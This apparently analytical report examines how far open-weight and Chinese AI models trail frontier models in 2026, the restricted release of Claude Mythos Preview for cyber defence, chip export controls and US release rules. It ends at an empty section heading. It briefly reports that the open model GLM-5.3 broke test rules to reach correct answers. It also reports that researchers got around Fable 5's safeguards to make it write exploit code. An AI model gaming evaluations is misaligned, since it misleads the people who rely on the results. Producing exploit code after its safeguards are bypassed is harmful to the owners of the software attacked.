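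Newspapers often give the gap as a percentage, which is even harder to interpret. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9% in May and 6% in June. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% and called that the lowest on record, although Stanford's April figure was lower.

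Percentage gaps also shrink as tests become too easy, because no model can score more than 100%. If a leader scores 50 out of 100 and a follower 40, the follower is 20% behind. When they have reached 95 and 92, the follower is 3% behind, but it may trail by as many months as before. On one of CAISI's school mathematics tests, all five models in the comparison scored between 97% and 100%, while on PortBench they scored between 42% and 80%.

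### Which date a gap belongs to

DeepSeek-R1 passed several of o1-preview's scores 4.3 months after o1-preview's release. A researcher charting that gap has to decide whether to plot it at September 2024, when o1-preview came out, or at January 2025, when R1 did.

The choice of date for plotting each gap can create a false trend. Suppose closed models pass ten thresholds in January, and open models pass four of them in April and the other six in October. If each gap is plotted at the date when the closed model passed the threshold, a chart made in May will show an average lag of three months for January, because it includes only the four gaps that have closed. By November, the January average will have risen to 6.6 months. On such a chart, the lag always appears to be shrinking at the recent end. Plotting each gap at the date when the open model closed it, as the comparison of public and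 private tests did, avoids this problem.

Analysts can also forecast when followers will reach today's frontier, which usually gives a longer lag. Scaling01 estimated that Claude Mythos Preview would score 161 on the ECI, and that on current trends Chinese models would reach that score in March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Separate trends for Moonshot and Z.ai gave a little under nine months.

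### Unreleased models

All these estimates use release dates, but the frontier includes models that only their developers can use. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. If it scores 161, no public model matched it until OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April. A follower that matches Mythos Preview would therefore look about two months closer to the frontier than it is.

For a weaker follower, the correction can be tiny, because the lag depends on when the frontier first passed the follower's level, not on how far ahead the best secret model is now. The first public model to beat Kimi K3's score came out on 5 March, so counting from Anthropic's internal date adds only nine days to K3's lag.

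Followers also finish their models before releasing them. If leaders and followers both wait two months, the lag between finished models is the same as the lag between released ones. American companies probably wait longer because they do more safety testing, and scaling01 guesses that this might make the true lag a month longer than it looks. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, reply that long waits are not new, since GPT-4's was 218 days. They estimate that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class as Mythos, at most 114 days after Mythos finished training. Unreleased models therefore justify adding something to every estimate, but they are weak evidence that the lag has recently become much longer than it looks.

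### Whether the lag is changing

Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis make the best case that the lag is shrinking. They divide language model history into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first important closed model of each. This took 8.5 months in the reasoning era, which began with o1-preview, and 4.8 months in the agent era, when Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5. They conclude that the lag halves with every era.

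Three eras are very few for such a rule, and the choice of starting model matters a lot. Opus 4.5 trailed Gemini 3 Pro by three points on the ECI and GPT-5.2 on the firm's own tests, so it was not the strongest model of its time on either measure. Open models took six months to pass GPT-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues also say they still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, although Kimi K3 may score higher on their tests.

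A few months earlier, Nathan Lambert (2026) took the opposite view in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*. He wrote that the lag was holding steady at about six months and would most likely stay between six and nine. The comparison of public and private tests found that the lag had been growing on both kinds of test since January 2025.

To make these claims easier to judge, the table applies one rule to one set of scores, Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026. It includes every open-weight model since the start of 2025 that beat the previous open record by at least one point. The lag is the time from the first closed model with a higher score to the open model, with no allowance for ties.

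| Open-weight model | Released | ECI score | First closed model above it | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, 17 December 2024 | 1.1 months |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | 28 May 2025 | 142.0 | o1, 17 December 2024 | 5.3 months |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 144.8 | o3, 16 April 2025 | 3.3 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 146.1 | o3, 16 April 2025 | 6.7 months |
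| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 5.7 months |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 150.9 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 4.6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 6.9 months |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | 4.4 months |

The average lag is 4.1 months for 2025 and 5.4 for 2026, but most of the difference comes from DeepSeek-R1, without which the 2025 average is 5.1 months. R1 beat the early versions of o1 that OpenAI had released in September 2024 and trailed only the full version, released five weeks before R1. Any trend that starts from R1 will show the lag growing, while ending with Kimi K3 will tend to show it shrinking. Between those two models the lag rises and falls without a clear direction, so Lambert's description best fits the results on public tests.

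The lag could still grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that export controls and a crackdown on distillation might cause Chinese models to trail by up to nine months. Even that predicted maximum would be only about two months longer than the lag for GLM-5.2.

### What a steady lag leaves open

The lag stayed roughly steady while the frontier sped up. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. If followers retrace the leaders' path L months later, and the frontier rises by r points a month, the gap in points is

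G = r × L

A seven-month lag means a gap of 3.5 points when the frontier rises by 6 points a year, as it did before reasoning models, and about 8 points when it rises by 14. Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same point in *On Kimi K3*. His median guess is that K3 is six months behind, a shorter lag than before, but he thinks each month now contains more progress.

Suppose a law halves the frontier's growth to 7 points a year. Followers who depend on copying the leaders also slow down seven months later, when they reach the point at which the leaders slowed. The lag is then still seven months, but the gap has fallen from 8 points to 4, so China would appear to be catching up. The lag would double only if the law slowed followers and leaders from the same day. A steady seven-month lag could therefore occur whether chips and money or rules set the pace.

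It also fits two opposite accounts of the followers. They may depend on the leaders to show them what works, so that slowing the leaders would slow everyone. Or they may have started later but do their own research just as fast, and would overtake the leaders if the leaders slowed down.

Compute spending gives a rough idea of how far followers should trail. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If effective compute at the frontier grows about fourteenfold a year, as Whitfill and colleagues' figures imply, a company with a tenth of the compute and equally good methods should be ten months behind. Z.ai is closer than that on public tests, which suggests it gets some help from the leaders' work. On private tests, open models trail by about as much as their budgets imply.

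The frontier has also paused once. GPT-4 scored 126.2 on the ECI in March 2023, and the best model of February 2024, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5. Open models caught up after this pause. In July 2024 Llama 3.1 came within about a point of the leader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Epoch AI counted the two as level. No open model then took the lead, and seven weeks later OpenAI opened a new gap with its first reasoning models. This fits the view that followers depend on leaders, but open models had only those seven weeks to move ahead.

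## The restricted release of Claude Mythos and the models that caught up

The wait for a freely downloadable model with equivalent hacking skill began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited it to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. Anthropic released a separate and slightly stronger successor, Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. By December, OpenAI, Z.ai and Moonshot had each released a model that at least one evaluator found close to one of the two. Because Mythos 5 is stronger, it matters which one a rival matched.

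### Whether Mythos Preview was a real jump

Anthropic had something to gain from describing its model as exceptionally powerful, and sceptics suspected it of exaggerating. In June, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) collected the public evidence on two easily confused skills, finding flaws in programs and building exploits (working code that takes advantage of a flaw).

The jump in exploit building was real. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test this skill, into a cybersecurity version of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released later in April, was about three months ahead (90% interval 1 to 5 months).

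The evidence on finding flaws is weaker, because no benchmark of that skill was still hard enough to separate the best models. Epoch AI's count of publicly recorded serious flaws for 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited free software project, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms overall and identified serious flaws more accurately, which saves people a lot of checking.

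The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models on something closer to a whole attack. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network and has 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 runs. AISI later tested a newer version of the model, which completed it in 6 of 10 runs and also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

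### GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after Anthropic's announcement. AISI found that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected.

Ten runs are too few to distinguish two models this close. A model with a true success rate of 20% will complete three or more runs out of ten about a third of the time. The comparison also made GPT-5.5 look relatively stronger than it was, because many early tests, apparently including AISI's, used an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Glasswing's partners received. Epoch AI found GPT-5.5 clearly worse at building exploits than the version the partners received.

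On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5. In the security company Irregular's test of complete attacks, it succeeded in 36.7% of runs, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. Two weeks later, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that OpenAI's specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. OpenAI therefore took between two and eleven weeks to catch up, depending on how strict the comparison is.

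Open-weight models were further behind. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI judged its cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. In July, AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, for which it gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest were within reach of a data analyst, and the hardest required ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 also matched Opus 4.6 on these tasks, a lag of four months. On The Last Ones, where each model had ten runs, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a lag of almost seven months.

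AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It trusted the range results less, because it had only a few ranges and couldn't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long task. It also warned that although open models had matched February's models, they would not necessarily match the jump in April soon.

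GLM-5.2 still worried some security researchers more than Mythos did. Joshua Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals could use a private AI agent at many points in their work without any company watching. GLM-5.2 was also cheaper than the Claude models it matched. At list prices, a full-length run on a cyber range cost about $46, compared with about $85 for the Claude models.

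Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July, but still no open model was close to Mythos Preview. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together, and TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average. GLM-5.2 had averaged step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. On a separate test of exploit building, published by CAISI's parent agency NIST, Kimi K3 achieved the most serious result on none of the 41 tasks, while the best models averaged 20.

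### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

That changed within weeks, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety controls. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that only selected security partners could use the model in the meantime.

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), gives the company's own comparison:

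| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (known flaws reproduced) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench (progress towards a full exploit) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym (exploits built, six-hour limit) | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3's lead on CyberGym means little, because Epoch AI suspects that the best models have reached the highest score the test allows. On the two harder tests, GLM-5.3 did far better than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the American models. Z.ai tested Fable 5 with a safeguard that sends some requests to a weaker model, so the true gap may be larger.

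Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all of this improvement came from two months of post-training. In the model card, Z.ai calls the hacking skill "emergent" and says it grew faster than the company expected, but Axios reported that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model on cyber tasks. Either way, a regulator who watched only for new pre-training runs would have had no warning.

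Two American assessments followed in September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, found that it could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could, and wrote that the comparable models Anthropic had expected "have now arrived". In one comparison reported by Blanco (2026) in *GLM-5.3*, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance.

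These scores call for some caution. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that Irregular saw the model succeed at multi-stage attacks but also break the rules in other tests. Real criminals do not have to follow a test's rules, but a model that gets its answers by cheating has not shown the skill the test was meant to measure.

In mid-October, Epoch AI estimated that open models were 6 to 7 months behind on cyber capabilities, as Alexander Barry explains in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that GLM-5.3 scored 160 points, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview scored 165. Some models' scores are based on only a few tests.

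Epoch AI measured the lag to the date of its analysis, about seven weeks after GLM-5.3's weights were released at the end of August. Measured to the release date, the lag was 4.2 months behind GPT-5.5 and 5.8 months behind GPT-5.4. Most of the apparent disagreement with AISI's 4 to 7 months therefore disappears when both figures are measured to a release date.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by 4 November. Like GLM-5.3, the model is an existing base model with much more post-training. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) reports that Moonshot said it had deliberately reduced the model's ability to write exploits before releasing the weights. If that worked, the restriction survives the weights' release better than most, although someone with enough compute might train the skill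 back in.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares the two models on three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the results of each:

| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Small company with basic protections, model starts inside | Completed 3 of 10 runs, 20 of 23 steps on average | Completed 2 of 10 runs, 19 of 23 steps on average |
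| Harder version, model starts outside | Completed 1 of 10 runs | Completed 0 of 10 runs, best run reached step 21 of 23 |
| Well-secured network with no planted weakness | Completed 0 of 12 runs | Completed 0 of 12 runs |

The results support AISI's conclusion that the two perform comparably on this kind of task. They don't show that Kimi is better, because a model with a 10% chance of success on the harder version would fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. Each of Kimi's successful runs cost about $42.

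AISI's ranges had no human defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and no cloud services, all of which would matter in a real company. AISI also didn't test exploit writing, the skill that Moonshot said it had reduced and in which Mythos Preview had improved most clearly. Kimi K3.1 Pro may therefore match Mythos 5 at moving through a poorly defended network but be well behind it at writing exploits.

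### How long the restriction kept its effect

The answer depends on what counts as catching up with Mythos Preview.

| What counts as catching up | Model | Date | Time since 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival closed model comes close | GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 16 days |
| An open-weight model builds exploits about as often in one comparison | GLM-5.3 | About 28 August | 4.7 months |
| An open-weight model matches the stronger Mythos 5 on simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | By 4 November | 6.9 months |

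A stricter standard would give a longer catch-up time. On Epoch AI's cyber index, no open model had reached Mythos Preview's score by mid-October, more than six months after the announcement. Anthropic's staff had used the model since 24 February, and counting from then would add six weeks to every figure in the table. Alex Stamos's guess in April that open models would need about six months to catch up in bug finding was close.

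Anthropic caused only part of this delay. It does not publish Claude's weights, so a criminal who wanted a private copy would have had to wait for an open model even if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everybody in April. The restriction kept out people who would have tried to misuse the model through Anthropic's service. It lost much of its effect on them after 16 days, when they could try GPT-5.5 instead, although OpenAI had safeguards and could close their accounts.

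The restricted release also kept out rivals who might have trained their models on Mythos Preview's answers. Z.ai announced its GLM-5.3 model 66 days after Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale. If Z.ai used Fable 5's answers in training, withholding Mythos Preview's answers in April and May may have delayed GLM-5.3. But the dates don't show whether Z.ai used Fable 5's answers or did all the work itself.

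Frontier models kept improving throughout. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had each scored 171 points on the cyber index, six more than Mythos Preview.

### What defenders did with the time

Defenders used the months of restricted release to find many flaws. Fasano and colleagues write that Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 in critical software. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported to Epoch AI's readers that the new models did as much testing in under three weeks as its staff would normally do in a year.

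Three weeks after the announcement, Martyna Chmura (2026) predicted in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* that repairing flaws would become a bottleneck. AI had made only the search for flaws much faster, and somebody still had to check each report, decide how urgent it was, write a repair and get it to users. She noted that Anthropic itself had warned that securing critical infrastructure might take years, while AI was advancing over months.

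By then Anthropic's models had found 22 flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them high-severity, and Mozilla had fixed several. Chmura expected the backlog to be worst in old systems and in free software, which often depends on a few volunteers. She also correctly predicted that other developers would have comparable models within three to twelve months.

A fix also protects nobody until users install it. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws in Firefox after the fixes were public but before users had received them. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An AI company can give defenders extra months by restricting its model, but only the software's maker can shorten the delay between publishing a fix and getting it to users.

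Glasswing gave defenders a long list of problems and a few months to start on them. That was useful because maintainers who know about a serious flaw can fix it before attackers exploit it. But if repairs are the bottleneck, as Chmura expected, having more people to write and check them would probably have helped more than another three months of restricted access.

### October 2026 and Lambert's second thoughts

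On 6 October, Nathan Lambert made the boldest argument against the restriction. He wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought attacks would have increased, but as an acceleration of an existing trend. His evidence was that GLM-5.3, whose weights had been public for more than a month, had crossed the same threshold and little seemed to have changed. Blanco likewise found no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October.

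A rush of disclosures followed, revealing critical flaws in widely used software, including GitLab, where programmers store and share code. People in the industry called it "Black October". Emergency security teams were overstretched. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals because it suspected hackers of stealing billions.

On 30 October, Lambert returned to the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He largely stood by his argument but was "nervous about it", and no longer thought "fine" was the right word. He now expected an expensive and difficult period in which the whole industry would have to change how it maintains software. He gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted instability, but still objected to those who had called a leaked Mythos "an actual disaster".

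October's events are poor evidence for either side because they don't show how much damage GLM-5.3 added. Many of them were disclosures, which defenders make to get flaws fixed, so a surge partly reflects success in finding flaws. Lambert himself notes that cryptocurrency companies were losing money to hackers long before these models existed. Researchers at the security company Dream also say that open AI agents had attacked Taiwan's government by mid-August, before GLM-5.3's weights were released.

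Lambert's original argument has a gap too. He used a calm September to judge what would have happened in April, but by September defenders had been able to use Mythos Preview for almost five months. The calm could mean that the model was never very dangerous, that the head start had worked, or only that criminals needed more than a month to learn to use a new tool.

### Defenders without access

Z.ai justified publishing GLM-5.3 by arguing that Anthropic's approach protects only the companies on its list. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," the company wrote, according to Axios. "It must also have an open shield." Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, and offered to scan the code of open-source projects.

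The argument has some force, because Glasswing reached about 50 organisations at first, and a town council or a volunteer who maintains a popular program had no obvious way to get access. Vetting can also deny help to people who plainly deserve it. Hugging Face, which hosts open models for much of the industry, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after American models refused to help.

But Z.ai's own actions support part of Anthropic's case. It gave selected partners GLM-5.3 two weeks before anyone else, which makes sense only if a head start is useful. Two weeks is about a tenth of the time Glasswing's partners had before an open model came close, and is not much time to repair an operating system. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary barrier with the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic still require from organisations using their most capable hacking models.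 Z.ai's scanning service also shows that a company can help small defenders without publishing weights, by running the model for them. Evaluators have also found that the safeguards on recent open models are weak.

A Lawfare column in July went further than Z.ai and called keeping dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle". It said governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on their desk. That is probably right over several years but too pessimistic over a few months, because criminals had to wait until late August for a private model with similar skill at building exploits.

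AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in every completed run, both models broke into the well-secured network that Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 had failed to breach. GPT-6 Astra was available by October. If open models stay four to seven months behind, one with the same ability will be free to download in the first half of 2027.

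## What export controls and release rules have done so far

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview voluntarily. The US government has been restricting AI for longer, by limiting which chips China can buy, and in June 2026 it also began to hold up particular models. In August OpenAI paused part of its own training. Each measure slowed somebody down, but only OpenAI's pause targeted models still in training.

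### What the chip controls restrict

The US Commerce Department's first rule, in October 2022, limited how fast a chip could calculate and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. This ruled out Nvidia's A100, which Chinese companies had been buying since 2020. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for China. They calculated about as fast as the originals but exchanged data more slowly, so the rule allowed them. The department banned both a year later and set much stricter limits on calculating speed. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had about 15% of the calculating speed of its H200 but could move data in and out of memory very quickly. It sold the H20 in China until April 2025, when the government restricted it too.

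Each redesign gave Chinese buyers a year or more of legal supply. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* that they bought 237,500 A800s and H800s and almost 1.5 million H20s. DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 H800s, less than 2% of the H800s in ChinaTalk's estimate. So R1 is good evidence that the 2022 rule was badly designed, but weak evidence about the stricter rules that followed.

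The controls have loosened as well as tightened. By April 2026 Nvidia was preparing to export the H200 to China, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), although ChinaTalk described the orders as in regulatory limbo. In 2025 China refused some Nvidia chips that Washington was still debating whether to sell. Helen Toner suggested in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that this might have been a bargaining position.

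Toner separates controls on chips from controls on the machines that make them. She judges any export control by what the buyer will do instead. A country that can't buy light bulbs from one seller will buy them from another, but only one company, in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. She thinks the case for controlling that equipment is much more straightforward than the case for controlling chips, because it keeps China dependent on American chips. She also thinks the government has enforced the equipment controls poorly, partly because the argument over chips took up so much attention.

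China's own production is still small. Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that Huawei, the leading Chinese chipmaker, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, its share could fall to around 1% by 2028.

### How much compute China has

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from 5% to 14%, largely because they count different things. ChinaTalk cites estimates from four sources, measured in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's top calculating speed with that of Nvidia's H100.

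| Source | Estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |

The total is about 2.8 million, or 14% of a world total of 20 million. A colleague who estimated it from what Chinese models need for training and customer use got nearly the same number. Without the rented chips, the share is 9%, close to the 10% that Epoch AI estimates has ended up in China since 2022. Counting only legal purchases and Huawei's chips lowers the share to 6%. Epoch AI's lowest estimate, which covers roughly those categories, is just over 5% at the end of 2025.

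Smuggling is very hard to measure. After news of an alleged plot to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China, ChinaTalk raised its estimate of the number of chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025 is 660,000, which would be about a third of China's compute. Epoch also found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

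Rented chips are the largest source and the least restricted. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use them for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. A reader replied that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad were probably the bigger obstacle. The reply is reasonable, since a training run can take place entirely inside one foreign data centre.

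### The case that the controls slowed China

Chinese developers behave as if chips are scarce. They pay smugglers for hardware that Nvidia won't service, and they rent computers in other countries. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese news outlet 36Kr that the company's problem was the embargo on high-end chips and had never been money. Chinese companies' share of legally sold compute has also fallen. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

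If effective compute at the frontier grows about fourteenfold a year, a developer that loses half its compute falls back by about three months, and one that loses two-thirds falls back by about five. Each loss causes a one-time setback, so the lag keeps growing only if the developer's share of the world's chips keeps shrinking. Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei suggests that this share might keep shrinking.

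### The case that they did not

China's best models kept coming out a few months behind the American ones. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, more than three years after the first controls, and Moonshot's stronger Kimi K3 followed in July. In June, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Axios. More than half of the compute in ChinaTalk's estimate is smuggled or rented abroad, so the controls raised the price of chips more than they cut off the supply.

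Even without export controls, Chinese companies might also have bought fewer chips than American ones. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. If they could afford only a tenth as much compute, export controls would explain little of the gap. But a company short of chips can't serve as many customers, so the shortage may be one reason for the low revenue.

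Another objection is that the controls pushed China to build its own chips. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new AI computing power in China, at least on paper. Toner replies that China already assumed by 2015 that the United States would cut it off, and that American action against the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei confirmed this well before 2022. The controls probably sped up an existing policy.

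### Why nobody can settle it

Nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without export controls. There is no similar country to compare China with, and chips bought before a ban stay in use for years, so each rule takes effect gradually.

Copying makes the effect of export controls even harder to judge. A developer that mostly follows American methods, or trains on American models' answers, may stay about six months behind whether it has many chips or few. In that case, a chip shortage would matter most if the developer tried to overtake the leaders, which no Chinese company has yet done.

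Toner adds that Washington never settled on a goal. Officials first talked about military uses and human rights abuses, which mostly don't need enormous clusters of chips, and later about China's ability to build the most advanced AI. Sacks then defined winning as selling more chips than China does, which makes every blocked sale a loss.

Unless Chinese developers would otherwise have been ahead of American ones, the controls cannot have delayed them by more than their lag, which is about four to seven months on public tests and up to ten on private ones. The actual delay is probably a few months, because lower revenue and a later start must explain some of the lag. There is no sign that the controls slowed progress at the frontier. When chips are scarce, blocked sales to China may even leave more for American developers.

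### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, deals with finished models. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. This period comes before even a limited release such as Project Glasswing, and the public may wait longer.

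A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*. Both versions ruled out a compulsory licence, but Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it.

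Even the full 30 days might delay a release by much less than a month, because a developer can do its own safety testing at the same time. Anthropic had already been working with government testers for nearly two years.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The administration used export law to take two models off the market ten days after signing an order that ruled out licensing. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, it received a directive to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

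The withdrawal was caused by a report from Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tried could write the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the withdrawal protected nobody from that particular technique. The government still had reason to worry, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and a more general way around the safeguards would have given the public the capabilities that Anthropic was reserving for defenders.

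The government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had confirmed the change. The episode also left users with a new filter, which Anthropic had trained to block the reported technique. It did so more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupted harmless coding work more often.

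Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system" and suggested that the administration was pursuing its feud with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. Anthropic supports a legal power to block unsafe releases, but it objected to the lack of a clear process and warned that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

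The order hardly affected the frontier, because the models already existed. The ban on foreign employees could have mattered more, since many of them may do research. Anthropic gave no figure for lost research time in its two statements.

The shutdown of Fable 5 may have affected Moonshot, a lab behind the frontier. Fable 5 was switched off for 19 of the 37 days between its release and that of Moonshot's Kimi K3, so Moonshot would have had only about 18 days to collect answers from it. That makes extensive copying from Fable 5 harder, though not impossible.

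### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable. At the government's request, OpenAI first gave access to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government approved access customer by customer. OpenAI argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including defenders.

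The models became available to everyone on 9 July, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here* (2026). The request therefore delayed public access by at most 13 days. OpenAI might have started with a smaller group anyway, and it used the preview to check whether its safeguards blocked legitimate work.

*From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk consultancy RANE, warned that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell their models abroad. The timing gives the warning about sales some support. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days after Fable 5 became unavailable, when foreign companies had just learned that Washington could cut off an American model overnight. That knowledge could influence what they buy long after a delay of two or three weeks has ended. The warning about innovation is weaker, because neither measure stopped American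 companies from developing their next models.

### OpenAI's August pause

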